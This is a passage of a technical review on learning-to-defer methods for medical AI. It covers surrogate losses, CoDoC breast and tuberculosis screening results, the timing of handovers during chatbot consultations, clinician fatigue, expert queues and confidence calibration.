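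| Option | Harm from missed cases | Harm from needless referrals | Nurse's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sends her home | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Model refers her | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Nurse decides | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The nurse should decide. A rule based on accuracy alone would have chosen the worst option, "not an emergency", because it is right 95% of the time, compared with 80.5% for the nurse. The result also depends on the estimate of the nurse's ability. If she referred 85% of patients with the syndrome instead of 90%, her total would rise to 1.04, and the model should refer the patient without consulting her.

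### Why training needs a substitute for the error count

In practice nobody knows p or q, so developers have to estimate them, or learn the choice directly, from past cases that record what the model saw, what the human answered and what was true. The number of errors that the model and deferral rule together make on those cases is hard to minimise directly, because developers train neural networks through many tiny adjustments, each in a direction that lowers the loss. A tiny adjustment usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, but occasionally it flips an answer and the number jumps, so the error count gives no direction to follow. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) give this as the reason direct minimisation is intractable for most kinds of model.

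Restricting the system to simple models doesn't remove the problem. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers and deferral rules that each divide the cases with a single straight boundary. Even when some such pair makes no errors, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair noticeably better than a coin toss unless the complexity classes NP and RP are the same, and most computer scientists expect them to differ. The researchers also found an exact method, but it works only for moderately sized problems.

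Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity designed so that minimising it also minimises the errors. Mozannar and Sontag built one by treating "defer" as an extra answer. A model that chooses between "emergency" and "not an emergency" gets a third output, and the system divides a total share of 1 among the three. For one training case, the loss is:

−log s(true answer) − e × log s(defer)

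Here s is the share an output receives, and e is 1 if the expert was right on that case and 0 if not.

The term −log s(true answer) is the usual loss for training a classifier. It is zero when the true answer's share is 1 and grows without limit as that share approaches zero. It pushes the model towards the right answer whether or not the expert was right.

The term −e × log s(defer) applies only when the expert was right. It pushes up the share for deferral, and because the shares must add up to 1, it competes with the other term. When the expert was wrong, nothing in the loss rewards deferral.

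Suppose that, among many cases that look alike to the model, 70% are not emergencies and 30% are, and the expert is right in 80%. The outputs "not an emergency", "emergency" and "defer" then have weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, which add up to 1.8. The loss is lowest when each output's share is its weight divided by that total, which gives 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. "Defer" has the largest share, so the system defers. If the expert were right in only 60% of these cases, the shares would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the model would answer "not an emergency". Minimising this loss therefore recovers the optimal rule, which is to defer exactly when the expert's chance of being right (q) is higher than the model's (p).

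Researchers call this property consistency. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) extends it to a family of losses that includes Mozannar and Sontag's. But the guarantee assumes that the model can represent any pattern in the data. For real models, Mozannar and Sontag added an adjustable weight that reduces the pressure to learn cases the expert already gets right. In simulations with very simple models, setting this weight to 0 made the combined system 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than a method that trained the classifier separately. Setting it to 1, which gives the original loss, produced no gain.

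Mozannar and colleagues later showed that existing surrogates, including this one, can fail to find an error-free pair of simple rules when one exists. They proposed a loss that finds it, but left open whether that loss also had the original consistency guarantee. Mao and colleagues say they settled the question in *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* with a family of losses that have both properties.

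### Training together or adding deferral later

Mozannar and Sontag's method trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, so the classifier can be fitted to the cases where the human is weak. Suppose a nurse judges older patients perfectly, and a simple model can learn to judge either older or younger patients well but not both. Trained with the deferral rule, the model can learn to judge the younger patients and leave the older ones to the nurse, whereas training it alone on all patients may make it mediocre for both groups.

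Joint training matters most when data are scarce. Mozannar and Sontag tested it on small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training gave a system accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for training separate models of the task and of the expert. The advantage was smaller on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, where joint training raised the area under the curve by between 0.016 and 0.043. This measure, which has a maximum of 1, shows how well a system ranks patients with a finding above those without it.

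Leitão's main objection to joint training in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2023) is that specialisation makes the classifier useless on the cases it is likely to defer. It can't advise the clinician on those cases or cover for a clinician who is absent. In the example above, nobody could judge the older patients competently while the nurse was away.

Adding a deferral rule to a finished model avoids this problem because the model stays the same. It is often the only option for a hospital that buys its AI from a manufacturer. The simplest version sets two cut-offs on the model's score and defers every case between them. Madras and colleagues found that this worked about as well as their fuller method when the human was highly accurate. But it couldn't adapt to a human who was reliable only for some groups, because it handles two patients with the same score the same way.

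*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that can account for such differences. It gives each case two weights, one for the model and one for the expert. The model's weight shrinks exponentially as its expected loss on the case grows, and the expert's weight does the same with the expert's expected loss. The system defers to the expert when the ratio of the model's weight to the expert's falls below a threshold. Suppose the model's expected loss is 0.30, the expert's is 0.20, and each 0.1 of loss shrinks a weight by a factor of e, about 2.7. The weights are then e⁻³ and e⁻², and their ratio is 0.37, apart from a constant that is the same for every case.

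That ratio depends only on the difference between the two losses, so setting a threshold on it reproduces the optimal rule for a finished model, which is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c. Soen and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a classifier. In practice, they use a version that departs slightly from this rule by giving more weight to answers on which the expert does well. This version performed competitively with common methods and held up better when the researchers corrupted the data in various ways. A service can also adjust the deferral rate without full retraining, which would help when staffing changes.

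### CoDoC in breast and tuberculosis screening

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) adds deferral to a finished medical AI. Google and DeepMind researchers developed it with outside partners and published the work in *Nature Medicine* in July 2023. An earlier version of that article, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), describes the method in detail.

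CoDoC learns from three pieces of information about each past case: the AI's score between 0 and 1 for the presence of disease, the clinician's opinion, and whether disease was present, as established by a biopsy or another test. It does not use the images. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, say that a few hundred examples are typically enough to train it.

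CoDoC uses these facts to estimate, for every possible score, whether the AI or the clinicians do better. Suppose that, among 100 past mammograms with scores near 0.5, the AI judged 55 correctly and the clinicians judged 80 correctly. CoDoC would then send a new mammogram with that score to a clinician. If the AI judged 97 of 100 mammograms with scores near 0.05 correctly and the clinicians judged 94 correctly, the AI would decide new cases with that score. The real calculation weighs sensitivity against specificity, according to a setting the developer chooses, instead of using plain accuracy.

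When the training data contain few cancers, many pairs of cut-offs fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC narrows these to one pair by smoothing the distribution of scores before comparing the AI with the clinicians. Smoothing made almost no difference with large datasets but improved results on new cases when the data were scarce.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the mammograms of 25,856 British women screened between 2012 and 2015, of whom 414 had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. Two people read each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. The researchers also used a smaller American dataset, and chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, half of them for testing. In Dhaka the task was to decide who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis, and the researchers used AI systems from five manufacturers. The table gives sensitivity, then specificity, in percent.

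| Test | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, deferring to double reading | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US mammograms, deferring to one reader | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 3 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |
| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 5 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 |

In the British test, CoDoC reduced the average number of human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7 without reducing sensitivity. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than double reading, although the reduction calculated from the specificities in the table is about a fifth. Dvijotham and Cemgil write that CoDoC achieved this without missing any true positives, which can only mean that it found as many cancers as double reading. Almost a third of the cancers confirmed within 39 months still went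 unflagged, some perhaps because they were not yet visible at the screening.

The American result is based on very few cancers, although it looks more impressive. The dataset contained 61 examinations with malignant lesions, split evenly between training and testing, so a sensitivity of 96.7% means about 29 cancers out of 30. CoDoC found about three more than the AI alone. The gain in specificity is much more certain because it comes from thousands of women without cancer.

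For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved specificity for three of the five AI systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, with no meaningful loss of sensitivity. It gave no clear benefit for the two strongest systems. The researchers then allowed CoDoC up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the test cases themselves, an unfair advantage that shows the best any rule based on the score could do. Even then, it barely improved on those two systems. The experiment tested only rules based on the score, so a rule that also used the image or the patient's history might still identify cases on which radiologists do better.

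All of these results come from simulations on old records. Whenever CoDoC deferred, the researchers looked up the opinion a clinician had given years earlier during ordinary work. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical", and no patient's care depended on it.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Every method described so far needs a human answer for at least some training cases. Leitão objects that learning to defer requires an answer from every human for every case, but a working team usually assigns one person to each decision. As a partial remedy, Mozannar and Sontag trained a model to predict the expert's mistakes from a labelled subset of photographs and used its predictions to fill in the rest. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the method that modelled the task and the expert separately.

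Madras and colleagues suggested that a group's answers can also stand in for one person's. CoDoC's results on the British data give this some support, since it improved the sensitivity or specificity of every individual reader, including those whose opinions it had not learned from.

Neither remedy keeps the rule up to date. Once a service uses the system, no clinician gives an opinion on the cases assigned to the model, so the records will not show if clinicians become better at them. A service could send a small random sample of these cases to clinicians to keep measuring how well both they and the model perform, though this would take some of the clinicians' time.

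The basic rule also assumes that an expert is available. Mozannar and colleagues allow a developer to cap the share of cases that the system defers, but a cap on the average doesn't help if ten deferrals arrive in one hour. Mao and colleagues extend the mathematics to several experts, each with their own accuracy and price on each case. Their method identifies the best expert for a case without accounting for who will be needed later.

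Leitão points out that choosing the best available person for each case in turn can use up that person's time on cases someone else could handle nearly as well. Suppose a senior doctor is right about 95% of easy cases and 90% of hard ones, and a junior doctor about 90% and 60%. Each can take 100 cases, and 100 easy cases arrive before 100 hard ones. Choosing case by case gives the senior doctor all the easy cases, because she is better at them, and leaves the hard ones to the junior doctor. Together they get about 155 of the 200 right. If the junior doctor takes the easy cases and the senior doctor takes the hard ones, they get about 180 right. Montreuil's *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proposes methods that defer to several experts at once, and lists adapting to a changing set of experts as ongoing work.

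Another assumption is that people judge deferred cases as well as they judged the same cases before. CoDoC's clinicians had read a normal mixture of easy and hard images without knowing of any deferral. In real use, they would receive mostly images that were difficult for the AI, and they would know why. This might make them more careful or tire them. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that AI support can bias clinicians without their noticing, and say that only prospective studies can measure the effect. A small change would matter. For the nurse at turn 5, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% reversed the decision.

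Good overall results can also hide unequal treatment. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and measured how much more often each system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate for both groups. When a standard method chose whichever of the two was more confident, the gap rose to 0.45. Adding the expert made the system less fair, and Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better. A hospital would have to check error rates for each group in the combined system, because checking the AI and the clinicians separately could miss such a gap.

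Finally, the optimal rule treats each case separately, which can fail even within one image. Findings in medical imaging often form a hierarchy; pneumonia, for instance, is a kind of lung disease. A system that decides on each finding separately might report pneumonia but still ask a radiologist whether the patient has any lung disease. Strong, Saha and colleagues (2026) show in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Learning to Defer for Medical Imaging* that such contradictions can occur even when the system follows the optimal rule for every finding. They tested two remedies. Searching only among coherent combinations of answers and deferrals removes the contradictions completely. Training the system to decide on the findings jointly is fast and almost eliminates them.

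The turns of a consultation also depend on one another. Leaving the woman with the model at turn 5 could be right if the nurse can still take over at turn 7, and wrong if the woman is about to close the chat. The one-case rule gives the same answer in both situations because it counts only the harm from the present decision, not what that decision makes possible later.

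## Choosing when to hand over during a consultation

A handover settles who makes all the remaining judgments in a consultation, so its timing can't depend on the present judgment alone. One argument seems to settle the timing easily. The model gets worse as the conversation goes on, so the clinician should take over at the crossing point, the stage at which the clinician becomes more reliable than the model. The argument needs five premises:

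1. The model becomes less reliable as the consultation continues.
2. The clinician's reliability holds steady, or falls more slowly.
3. Someone can tell when the crossing point has arrived.
4. A clinician who enters at that stage judges as well as one who was there from the beginning.
5. Nothing the model has already done limits what the clinician can achieve.

If all five are true, the conclusion follows, apart from the price of the clinician's time. In practice each of them can fail.

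### Objections to the crossing-point argument

Models' scores fall in some conversations and rise in others, so a service has to check whether its own model declines before planning a handover around that decline. Guo and colleagues suspect that the losses they measured are a side effect of training models on human ratings. If they are right, a model trained differently might not decline, and the right stage for a handover could change when the service adopts a new model.

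The patient's later questions may be harder for the clinician as well as the model. In that case, the model can lose accuracy and still be more accurate than the clinician at every stage. A service that measured only the model's accuracy would then hand over to the clinician and get worse judgments.

A clinician who takes over late also has to rely on the transcript for the early questions, because she didn't hear how the patient answered them. Experiments in which one AI replaces another give a rough idea of what can be lost in a handover. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared a single agent that kept its memory between attempts with a chain of agents, each taking over from the one before. With GPT-6 Astra, the single agent averaged 4.57 marks out of 5 in its later attempts, and the chain averaged 4.12. With three of the four models tested, the eighth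 agent in the chain did only as well as a single agent after about four attempts.

*The Handoff Tax* (2026) found much smaller losses in conversations that revealed a coding task piece by piece. A cheaper GPT model scored 85 alone. Switching to a more expensive model early in the conversation raised the score to 96, and switching late raised it to 94 at less than half the cost. Quality suffered only when the earlier turns had already produced part of the finished work, so a handover seems to do little harm if the newcomer only has to read instructions rather than continue half-finished work. A consultation transcript contains both, because it includes the patient's symptoms and advice she may have acted on. Neither experiment accounted for the minutes a nurse would need to read the transcript.

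An early error may cause harm before anyone takes over. If a wrong first answer leads the woman with back pain to close the chat, a handover planned for turn 7 never happens. If she stays but loses several hours, her nerves may already be damaged when the clinician takes over. Past harm is the same whoever continues, so it is not in itself a reason for or against handing over. But it changes how much the clinician can still improve the outcome, so nobody can infer the clinician's likely performance at turn 7 from a test on fresh cases.

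### A worked example with four stages

An invented numerical example makes these objections easier to weigh. A consultation has four stages, and the table gives the expected cost of each judge's errors at each stage. The clinician's figures also include the cost of her time.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 12 | 20 | 26 |
| Clinician | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |

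The clinician's task also gets harder, but more slowly than the model's. Entering after stage one adds a one-time loss of 5 to account for reading the transcript and for anything it leaves out. The model's loss first exceeds the clinician's at stage three.

| Clinician takes over | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 14 + 16 + 18 + 20 | 68 |
| At stage two | 5 + 5 + 16 + 18 + 20 | 64 |
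| At stage three | 5 + 12 + 5 + 18 + 20 | 60 |
| At stage four | 5 + 12 + 20 + 5 + 20 | 62 |
| Never | 5 + 12 + 20 + 26 | 63 |

Handing over at stage three gives the lowest total. The one-case rule hands over too late because it considers only the current stage. At stage three it compares the model's 20 with the clinician's 18 plus the entry cost of 5, and keeps the model. At stage four it compares 26 with 25 and hands over, for a total of 62. The rule weighs the entry cost against the benefit from a single stage, but a clinician who takes over at stage three saves 2 there and 6 at stage four, which together exceed the entry cost.

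The crossing-point argument gives the right answer here, but only because the entry cost is moderate. If the entry cost were 9, handing over at stage three would total 64, and leaving the model in charge throughout would be best at 63, even though the clinician is better at the last two stages. The entry cost could also grow as the transcript gets longer. Errors and time total 4 more for a handover at stage two than at stage three, so the earlier handover becomes better if the entry cost rises by more than 4 between the two stages. The best time to hand over can therefore be before or after the crossing point, and in some cases it is best not to hand over at all.

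The best time to hand over changes again if some patients leave early. Suppose half of all patients close the chat after stage three. From stage three onwards, an immediate handover then costs 18 + 5 + half of 20, or 33. Waiting until stage four costs 20 + half of 25, or 32.5, which is slightly better because the entry cost applies only to the patients who stay. But if the patients who leave are the ones the model has wrongly reassured, the model's cost at stage three should be higher than 20, which favours handing over earlier.

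### Looking ahead with Sequential Learning-to-Defer

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, built a rule that looks beyond the current stage. At each step, it compares having the expert act now with having the AI act now and leaving the next chance to defer until one step later. Both options then follow the same plan, in which the AI acts at some steps and the expert at others, so the comparison isolates the effect of delaying deferral by one step.

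Let V(expert) be the total reward that the method expects, from now until the end, if the expert acts at this step, and V(AI) the total if the AI acts. Each deferral costs c. The system defers when

P( V(AI) < V(expert) − c ) > τ

where P is a probability and τ is a threshold that the developer sets. A probability comes in because nobody knows exactly how patients will respond to each treatment. The method estimates a range of plausible responses from past records, draws a number of versions from that range, and counts how often deferring now comes out ahead. If it does so in 70 versions out of 100, the system defers with τ at 0.6 and leaves the AI in charge with τ at 0.8. Joshi and colleagues suggest a smaller c in critical care than in chronic illness, which makes the system defer more readily.

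The value of waiting depends on what the method would do later, so it calculates backwards from the last step. In the four-stage example, which uses costs instead of rewards, a model still in charge at stage four should hand over, since handing over costs 25 and continuing costs 26. At stage three, handing over costs 5 + 18 + 20, or 43, and waiting costs 20 + 25, or 45, so the service should hand over. At stage two, handing over costs 59 and waiting costs 12 + 43, or 55, so it should wait. At stage one, starting with the model costs 5 + 55, the same total of 60 as before. Listing every option is just as easy with four stages, but the backward calculation takes far less work when each stage has many possible patient states.

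The example differs from Joshi and colleagues' published method only in making a handover permanent. In their method, a deferral gives the expert a single step, after which the AI may act again, and the penalty c applies every time. In the example, the penalty applies once, when the human takes over, so the calculation must also track who is already in charge.

They ran four tests. The synthetic test was a chain of eight states over 15 steps, in which one state carried a penalty and the AI's actions made reaching it more likely. The effects of the actions reversed partway through. In the diabetes test, a simulator gradually changed one adolescent's physiology into another's over 24 hours, so the AI's insulin policy suited the patient less and less. The two HIV tests used the records of 32,960 patients, whose virus can become resistant to a drug that once worked. Deferring meant moving to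 the second-line therapy in medical guidelines in one HIV test, and using a first-line therapy that clinical collaborators had supplied for a different viral subtype in the other. The table gives the total reward before subtracting any penalty for deferral.

| Test | AI alone | Expert alone | Looking one step ahead | Full method | Steps deferred by full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −1.80 | 5.49 | 5.58 | 8.03 | 51% |
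| Diabetes | 13.20 | 34.24 | 36.82 | 36.93 | 40% |
| HIV, second-line therapy | 5.84 | 14.12 | 9.67 | 14.79 | 34% |
| HIV, viral subtype | 3.29 | 5.63 | 4.59 | 8.75 | 46% |

The benefit of looking ahead is clearest in the synthetic test. When deferral was free, the version that considered only the immediate reward deferred in the penalty state, after the damage was done, whereas the full method deferred in the states that led there. In the diabetes test, the two versions performed almost equally well because insulin acts quickly and its immediate effect is a good guide to its later one. A service whose errors show up at once may not need the full method.

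For second-line HIV therapy, the full method's lead over the expert alone is within the margin of error. The better-supported gain is that it used the expert's treatment at only a third of the steps. That gain depended on accounting for uncertainty. When the researchers drew one plausible version of patients' responses instead of many, the total fell from 14.79 to 9.31, well below the expert alone. When they assumed that responses never change over time, the total fell to 11.02 and the system deferred to the expert at 63% of steps.

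Joshi and colleagues also tried a method that defers permanently, which is closer to a handover. It did badly, scoring 3.04 in the synthetic test and never deferring in the diabetes test. This is weak evidence against permanent handovers, because the method was given no information about how the expert would act.

The system can also show the expert why it deferred, by separating how much of the uncertainty comes from too little data and how much from the patient's condition being unpredictable. In one diabetes case, lack of data accounted for about 1% of the total uncertainty, so collecting more records would hardly have helped, and the useful response was to choose the treatment carefully.

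Of the proposed methods for timing deferral, Joshi and colleagues' comes closest to addressing an AI that becomes less reliable during a consultation. The AI's policy is fixed, but the patient moves away from the conditions it learned from. A chatbot can decline for a different reason, when its own earlier replies mislead it. To apply the method to a chatbot, a developer would have to reduce the conversation to a manageable number of states, defined by features such as the stage reached, the warning signs reported and whether the chatbot has already offered a diagnosis. Joshi and colleagues didn't test this, and the experts in their study were either simulated or standard therapies.

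### DoC and the decision to wait

Ge and colleagues study emergency conversations in which an ambulance crew questions the patient while a model listens. Their training method, DoC, published in November 2026, teaches the model when to commit to a diagnosis. When the model outputs "DEFER", it waits and does not hand the decision to the crew.

Training is difficult because the records give the correct diagnosis for each conversation but not the moment at which a listener could reasonably have known it. Ge and colleagues estimate that moment. They ask a diagnosis model for eight answers at each point in the conversation, and find the earliest point after the opening exchanges from which at least six of the eight are always right. They first train the listening model to wait before that point and diagnose after it, and then refine it with three rewards:

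- **Timeliness.** Committing during the opening exchanges costs 1 point, whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. After that, a correct commitment loses up to 1 point for delay before the estimated moment and up to 1 more after it. A wrong one loses nothing here, so a fast wrong guess has no advantage over a slow one.
- **First-commitment accuracy.** A correct first diagnosis earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4.5, and never committing loses 1.5.
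- **Stability.** From the first commitment onwards, each correct output counts as +1 and each wrong diagnosis or return to waiting counts as −1. The reward is the average.

These weights determine how confident the model should be before it names a diagnosis. At the very end of a conversation, a correct first diagnosis usually totals 0 points, a wrong one −5.5 and continued silence −3.5. Naming a diagnosis scores better on average than silence whenever it has more than about a 36% chance of being right. This may be reasonable for a suggestion to a trained crew, who can ignore it, but the same weights would be dangerous in a chatbot that advises patients directly.

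Ge and colleagues applied the method to a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and tested it on 60 transcripts of simulated emergency calls and 69 consultations in which doctors took a medical history. The model's first commitment was right in 76.7% of the emergency calls and 51.2% of the consultations, compared with 10.6% and 15.9% for the same model without the training. Claude Opus 5, with extended reasoning off, reached 82.8% and 53.6%, and GPT-6 Sol reached 75.0% and 48.8%. In the emergency calls, DoC committed after 22% of the conversation on average, whereas the crews first named the diagnosis after about 62%.

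A clinician with emergency medical training then rated DoC's behaviour in the 60 emergency calls. She or he judged it helpful in 35, neutral in 5 and harmful in 20. The most common complaint was a wrong diagnosis, but some harmful cases had other causes:

- A patient reported burning up and shivering, and the model committed to heat stroke before hearing how long he had been outside. Heat stroke was correct, but the clinician thought an infection was still possible and rated the early commitment harmful.
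- A woman had the worst headache of her life, and the model chose head injury. It changed to stroke, the correct answer, more than 20 utterances after the crew found weakness in her left hand.
- A confused man had a blood sugar of 52, and the crew gave him glucose. The model waited throughout and never mentioned low blood sugar.
- A patient had chest pain from a suspected heart problem. The model said so early on, but later switched repeatedly to cardiac arrest while the patient was still talking.

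The man with low blood sugar shows why waiting needs a limit. The model's delay did little harm because he had a crew beside him, but a patient alone with a chatbot would have had no help. A sensible service would hand over to a human when the model waits too long. But waiting is an unreliable sign that the model would be wrong. When the researchers forced the model to name a diagnosis at every point in the emergency calls, it was wrong at 1,452 points, and in normal use it had waited at only 504 of those (35%). The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 33%.

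The clinician also diagnosed the same calls step by step without seeing the model's output, which provides a rare comparison of a model and a human at several stages. After 30% of the conversation, DoC was right in 70.0% of calls and the clinician in 61.7%. DoC was at least as accurate until halfway through, but by the end the clinician led by 90.0% to 80.0%. Both improved as evidence arrived, and the clinician improved more. The crossing-point argument can therefore hold without its first premise, because it only requires the clinician's advantage to grow.

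The comparison was small, involving one clinician, and the ten-point gap at the end amounts to six calls. Waiting counted as an error for both sides, which may have penalised a cautious human early on. The clinician had also read every conversation from its beginning, so the study didn't measure the disadvantage of entering late.

### Clinicians who tire

Most deferral methods treat the human as equally reliable all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. At those rates, 1,000 women without cancer would receive about 173 false alarms in the early morning and 283 in the late morning.

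The method treats the classifier as fixed and the human's accuracy as changing over time, so the same image may go to the radiologist at nine and stay with the AI at noon. One version learns a separate deferral rule for each position in the working session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information from case to case and takes the outcome of the expert's most recent checked decision as an input.

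They tested both on CheXpert (224,316 chest X-rays) with a simulated radiologist. The radiologist's accuracy followed the pattern in a study of residents' fatigue. It fell through each day, recovered partly after a midday break and recovered less towards the end of the week. The area under the curve, averaged over 14 findings, rose from 0.792 with a rule that ignored time to 0.837 with separate rules for each position. For emergency patients it rose from 0.774 to 0.807. These gains are probably larger than a hospital would see, because the researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

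Tracking elapsed time alone may provide most of the benefit. In a separate test on everyday photographs, withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points, as long as the expert followed the pattern seen in training. Feedback mattered more when the expert had an unexpected lapse. But the system receives feedback only on cases it defers, so Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check whether a tired radiologist has recovered.

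In that method, fatigue depends on the hour, regardless of what the system does. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) makes fatigue depend on the workload the system creates. Each deferred case adds one unit of work, and cases the AI handles add none. In one of the paper's simulated curves, applied to a session of 100 cases, the expert's accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 5 deferred cases, then falls towards a floor of 70%, passing 85% after about 38. Sending an easy case to a clinician who has time for it can therefore still do harm, by making her less accurate on a hard case later.

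This makes the problem sequential again, and Zhang and colleagues solve it by training a policy on whole sessions, with upper and lower limits on the number of deferrals. At the same share of deferred cases, the policy was more accurate than existing methods on their image datasets. All the fatigue was simulated, and the expert recovered only overnight. For a service that talks to patients, the method implies that a handover would reduce a nurse's reliability more than a single question would, because she has to handle the rest of the conversation.

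### Changing experts and queues

A service may not know in advance how its experts' reliability will change or who will be on duty. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns while it works. The available experts change from case to case, their accuracy may change over time, and the system gets feedback only on whether the answer it used was correct.

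Dang and colleagues measure regret, the system's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule of the same kind, chosen with hindsight. They prove that, under certain assumptions, regret over T cases grows no faster than T to the power 2/3. The bound on average regret per case therefore halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold. To get this guarantee, the system must keep learning by sometimes picking at random among all available options, including possible diagnoses as well as experts, which would be hard to accept in medicine.

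Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, avoid random choices by using old records in which every expert gave a forecast. Their model assumes that conditions switch between hidden regimes, as a hospital's might between an ordinary week and an epidemic. It also assumes that experts' errors are partly correlated, so consulting one expert provides information about the others. If two experts' forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 within a regime, seeing one reduces the variance of the estimate for the other by 0.6 squared, or 36%.

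On time series from Delhi, Jena and Melbourne, the method had a lower total of errors and fees than eight alternatives. In Delhi it consulted an expert in only 8 of 472 rounds. However, the experts were simple forecasting programs, and the correct value always became known after each round, whereas a triage service seldom finds out what happened to the patients it sent home.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models experts who are always right but may be busy, so deferred questions join a queue. The penalty for a deferral combines the expert's fee with the extra waiting it causes for everyone behind it. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10. If the penalty for a deferral is 2 when the queue is empty, the system should defer any answer with less than an 80% chance of being right. If a backlog raises that penalty to 5, the threshold drops to 50%,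 and an answer that is 70% likely to be right goes to the user unchecked. When the experts can finish at most one question at a time, the total waiting penalty for clearing a queue of b questions is proportional to b(b + 1), so it is 3.6 times as large for a queue of eight as for a queue of four.

The system starts with no data on the language model's accuracy at each confidence level, and gets data only from questions that experts have finished reviewing. It therefore starts with a worst-case estimate for each level. If an initial estimate were too high, the system could accept every answer at that level, and the error would never be corrected because experts would review no more of those answers. On medical multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-4B, accounting for the queue of questions awaiting review made no difference when experts finished each question before the next arrived, but was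 essential when they couldn't.

The queue model applies the same penalty per hour of waiting to every case. That suits exam questions, but a woman with numbness and a full bladder can't wait as long as a man with a stiff neck. The system also can't control the order in which experts take the cases. A clinical version would need a separate waiting penalty for each level of urgency.

These methods differ in whose reliability they allow to change:

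| Method | The AI | The human or other expert |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Declines, as patients move away from what a fixed policy learned | Follows a practice learned from records; no fatigue |
| Ge and colleagues | Gains evidence as the conversation goes on; no decline | Plays no part in the rule |
| Mou and colleagues | Fixed | Declines or recovers with time |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed | Improves briefly, then declines with each deferred case |
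| Dang and colleagues | Learns from each case | Come and go, and may decline |
| Montreuil and colleagues | May improve or decline as conditions change | Forecasting programs that may improve or decline |
| Saketos and colleagues | Fixed, though its accuracy is unknown at first | Always right, but may have a queue |

None of them combines a chatbot that gets worse during a conversation with a clinician who tires during a shift, and none includes a one-time cost for bringing the clinician in. Combining these can reverse the decision about whether to hand over. Suppose that, late in a shift, tiredness adds 4 to the clinician's cost at every stage of the worked example. At stage four her cost is 24 and the model's is 26, but the saving of 2 is now less than the entry cost of 5. Handing over at stage three now totals 68 and at stage four 66, while leaving the model in charge still totals 63.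 A patient with the same symptoms should therefore go to the clinician early in her shift but stay with the model late in it, unless a fresh colleague is available.

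## Whether a model's confidence can be trusted when the context changes

Every deferral rule described so far requires p, the chance that the model is right on the case at hand. The easiest way to estimate p is to use the model itself. A developer can ask a language model to state its confidence as a percentage, read off the probability it gives to the words of its answer (the token probability), or ask it the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. None of these methods requires records of what clinicians would have decided. The risk arises when a developer chooses a threshold on old cases and then applies it after a context shift, which is a difference between the conditions of testing and use, such as another hospital or a longer conversation.

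### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Formally, for every level of confidence x,

P(answer is right | confidence = x) = x

The usual measure of departures from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The developer sorts n answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

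ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose 100 answers fall into two bins. The first holds 60 answers with an average confidence of 95%, and 85% of them are right. The second holds 40 answers with an average confidence of 70%, and 75% of them are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, and both gaps add to the ECE.

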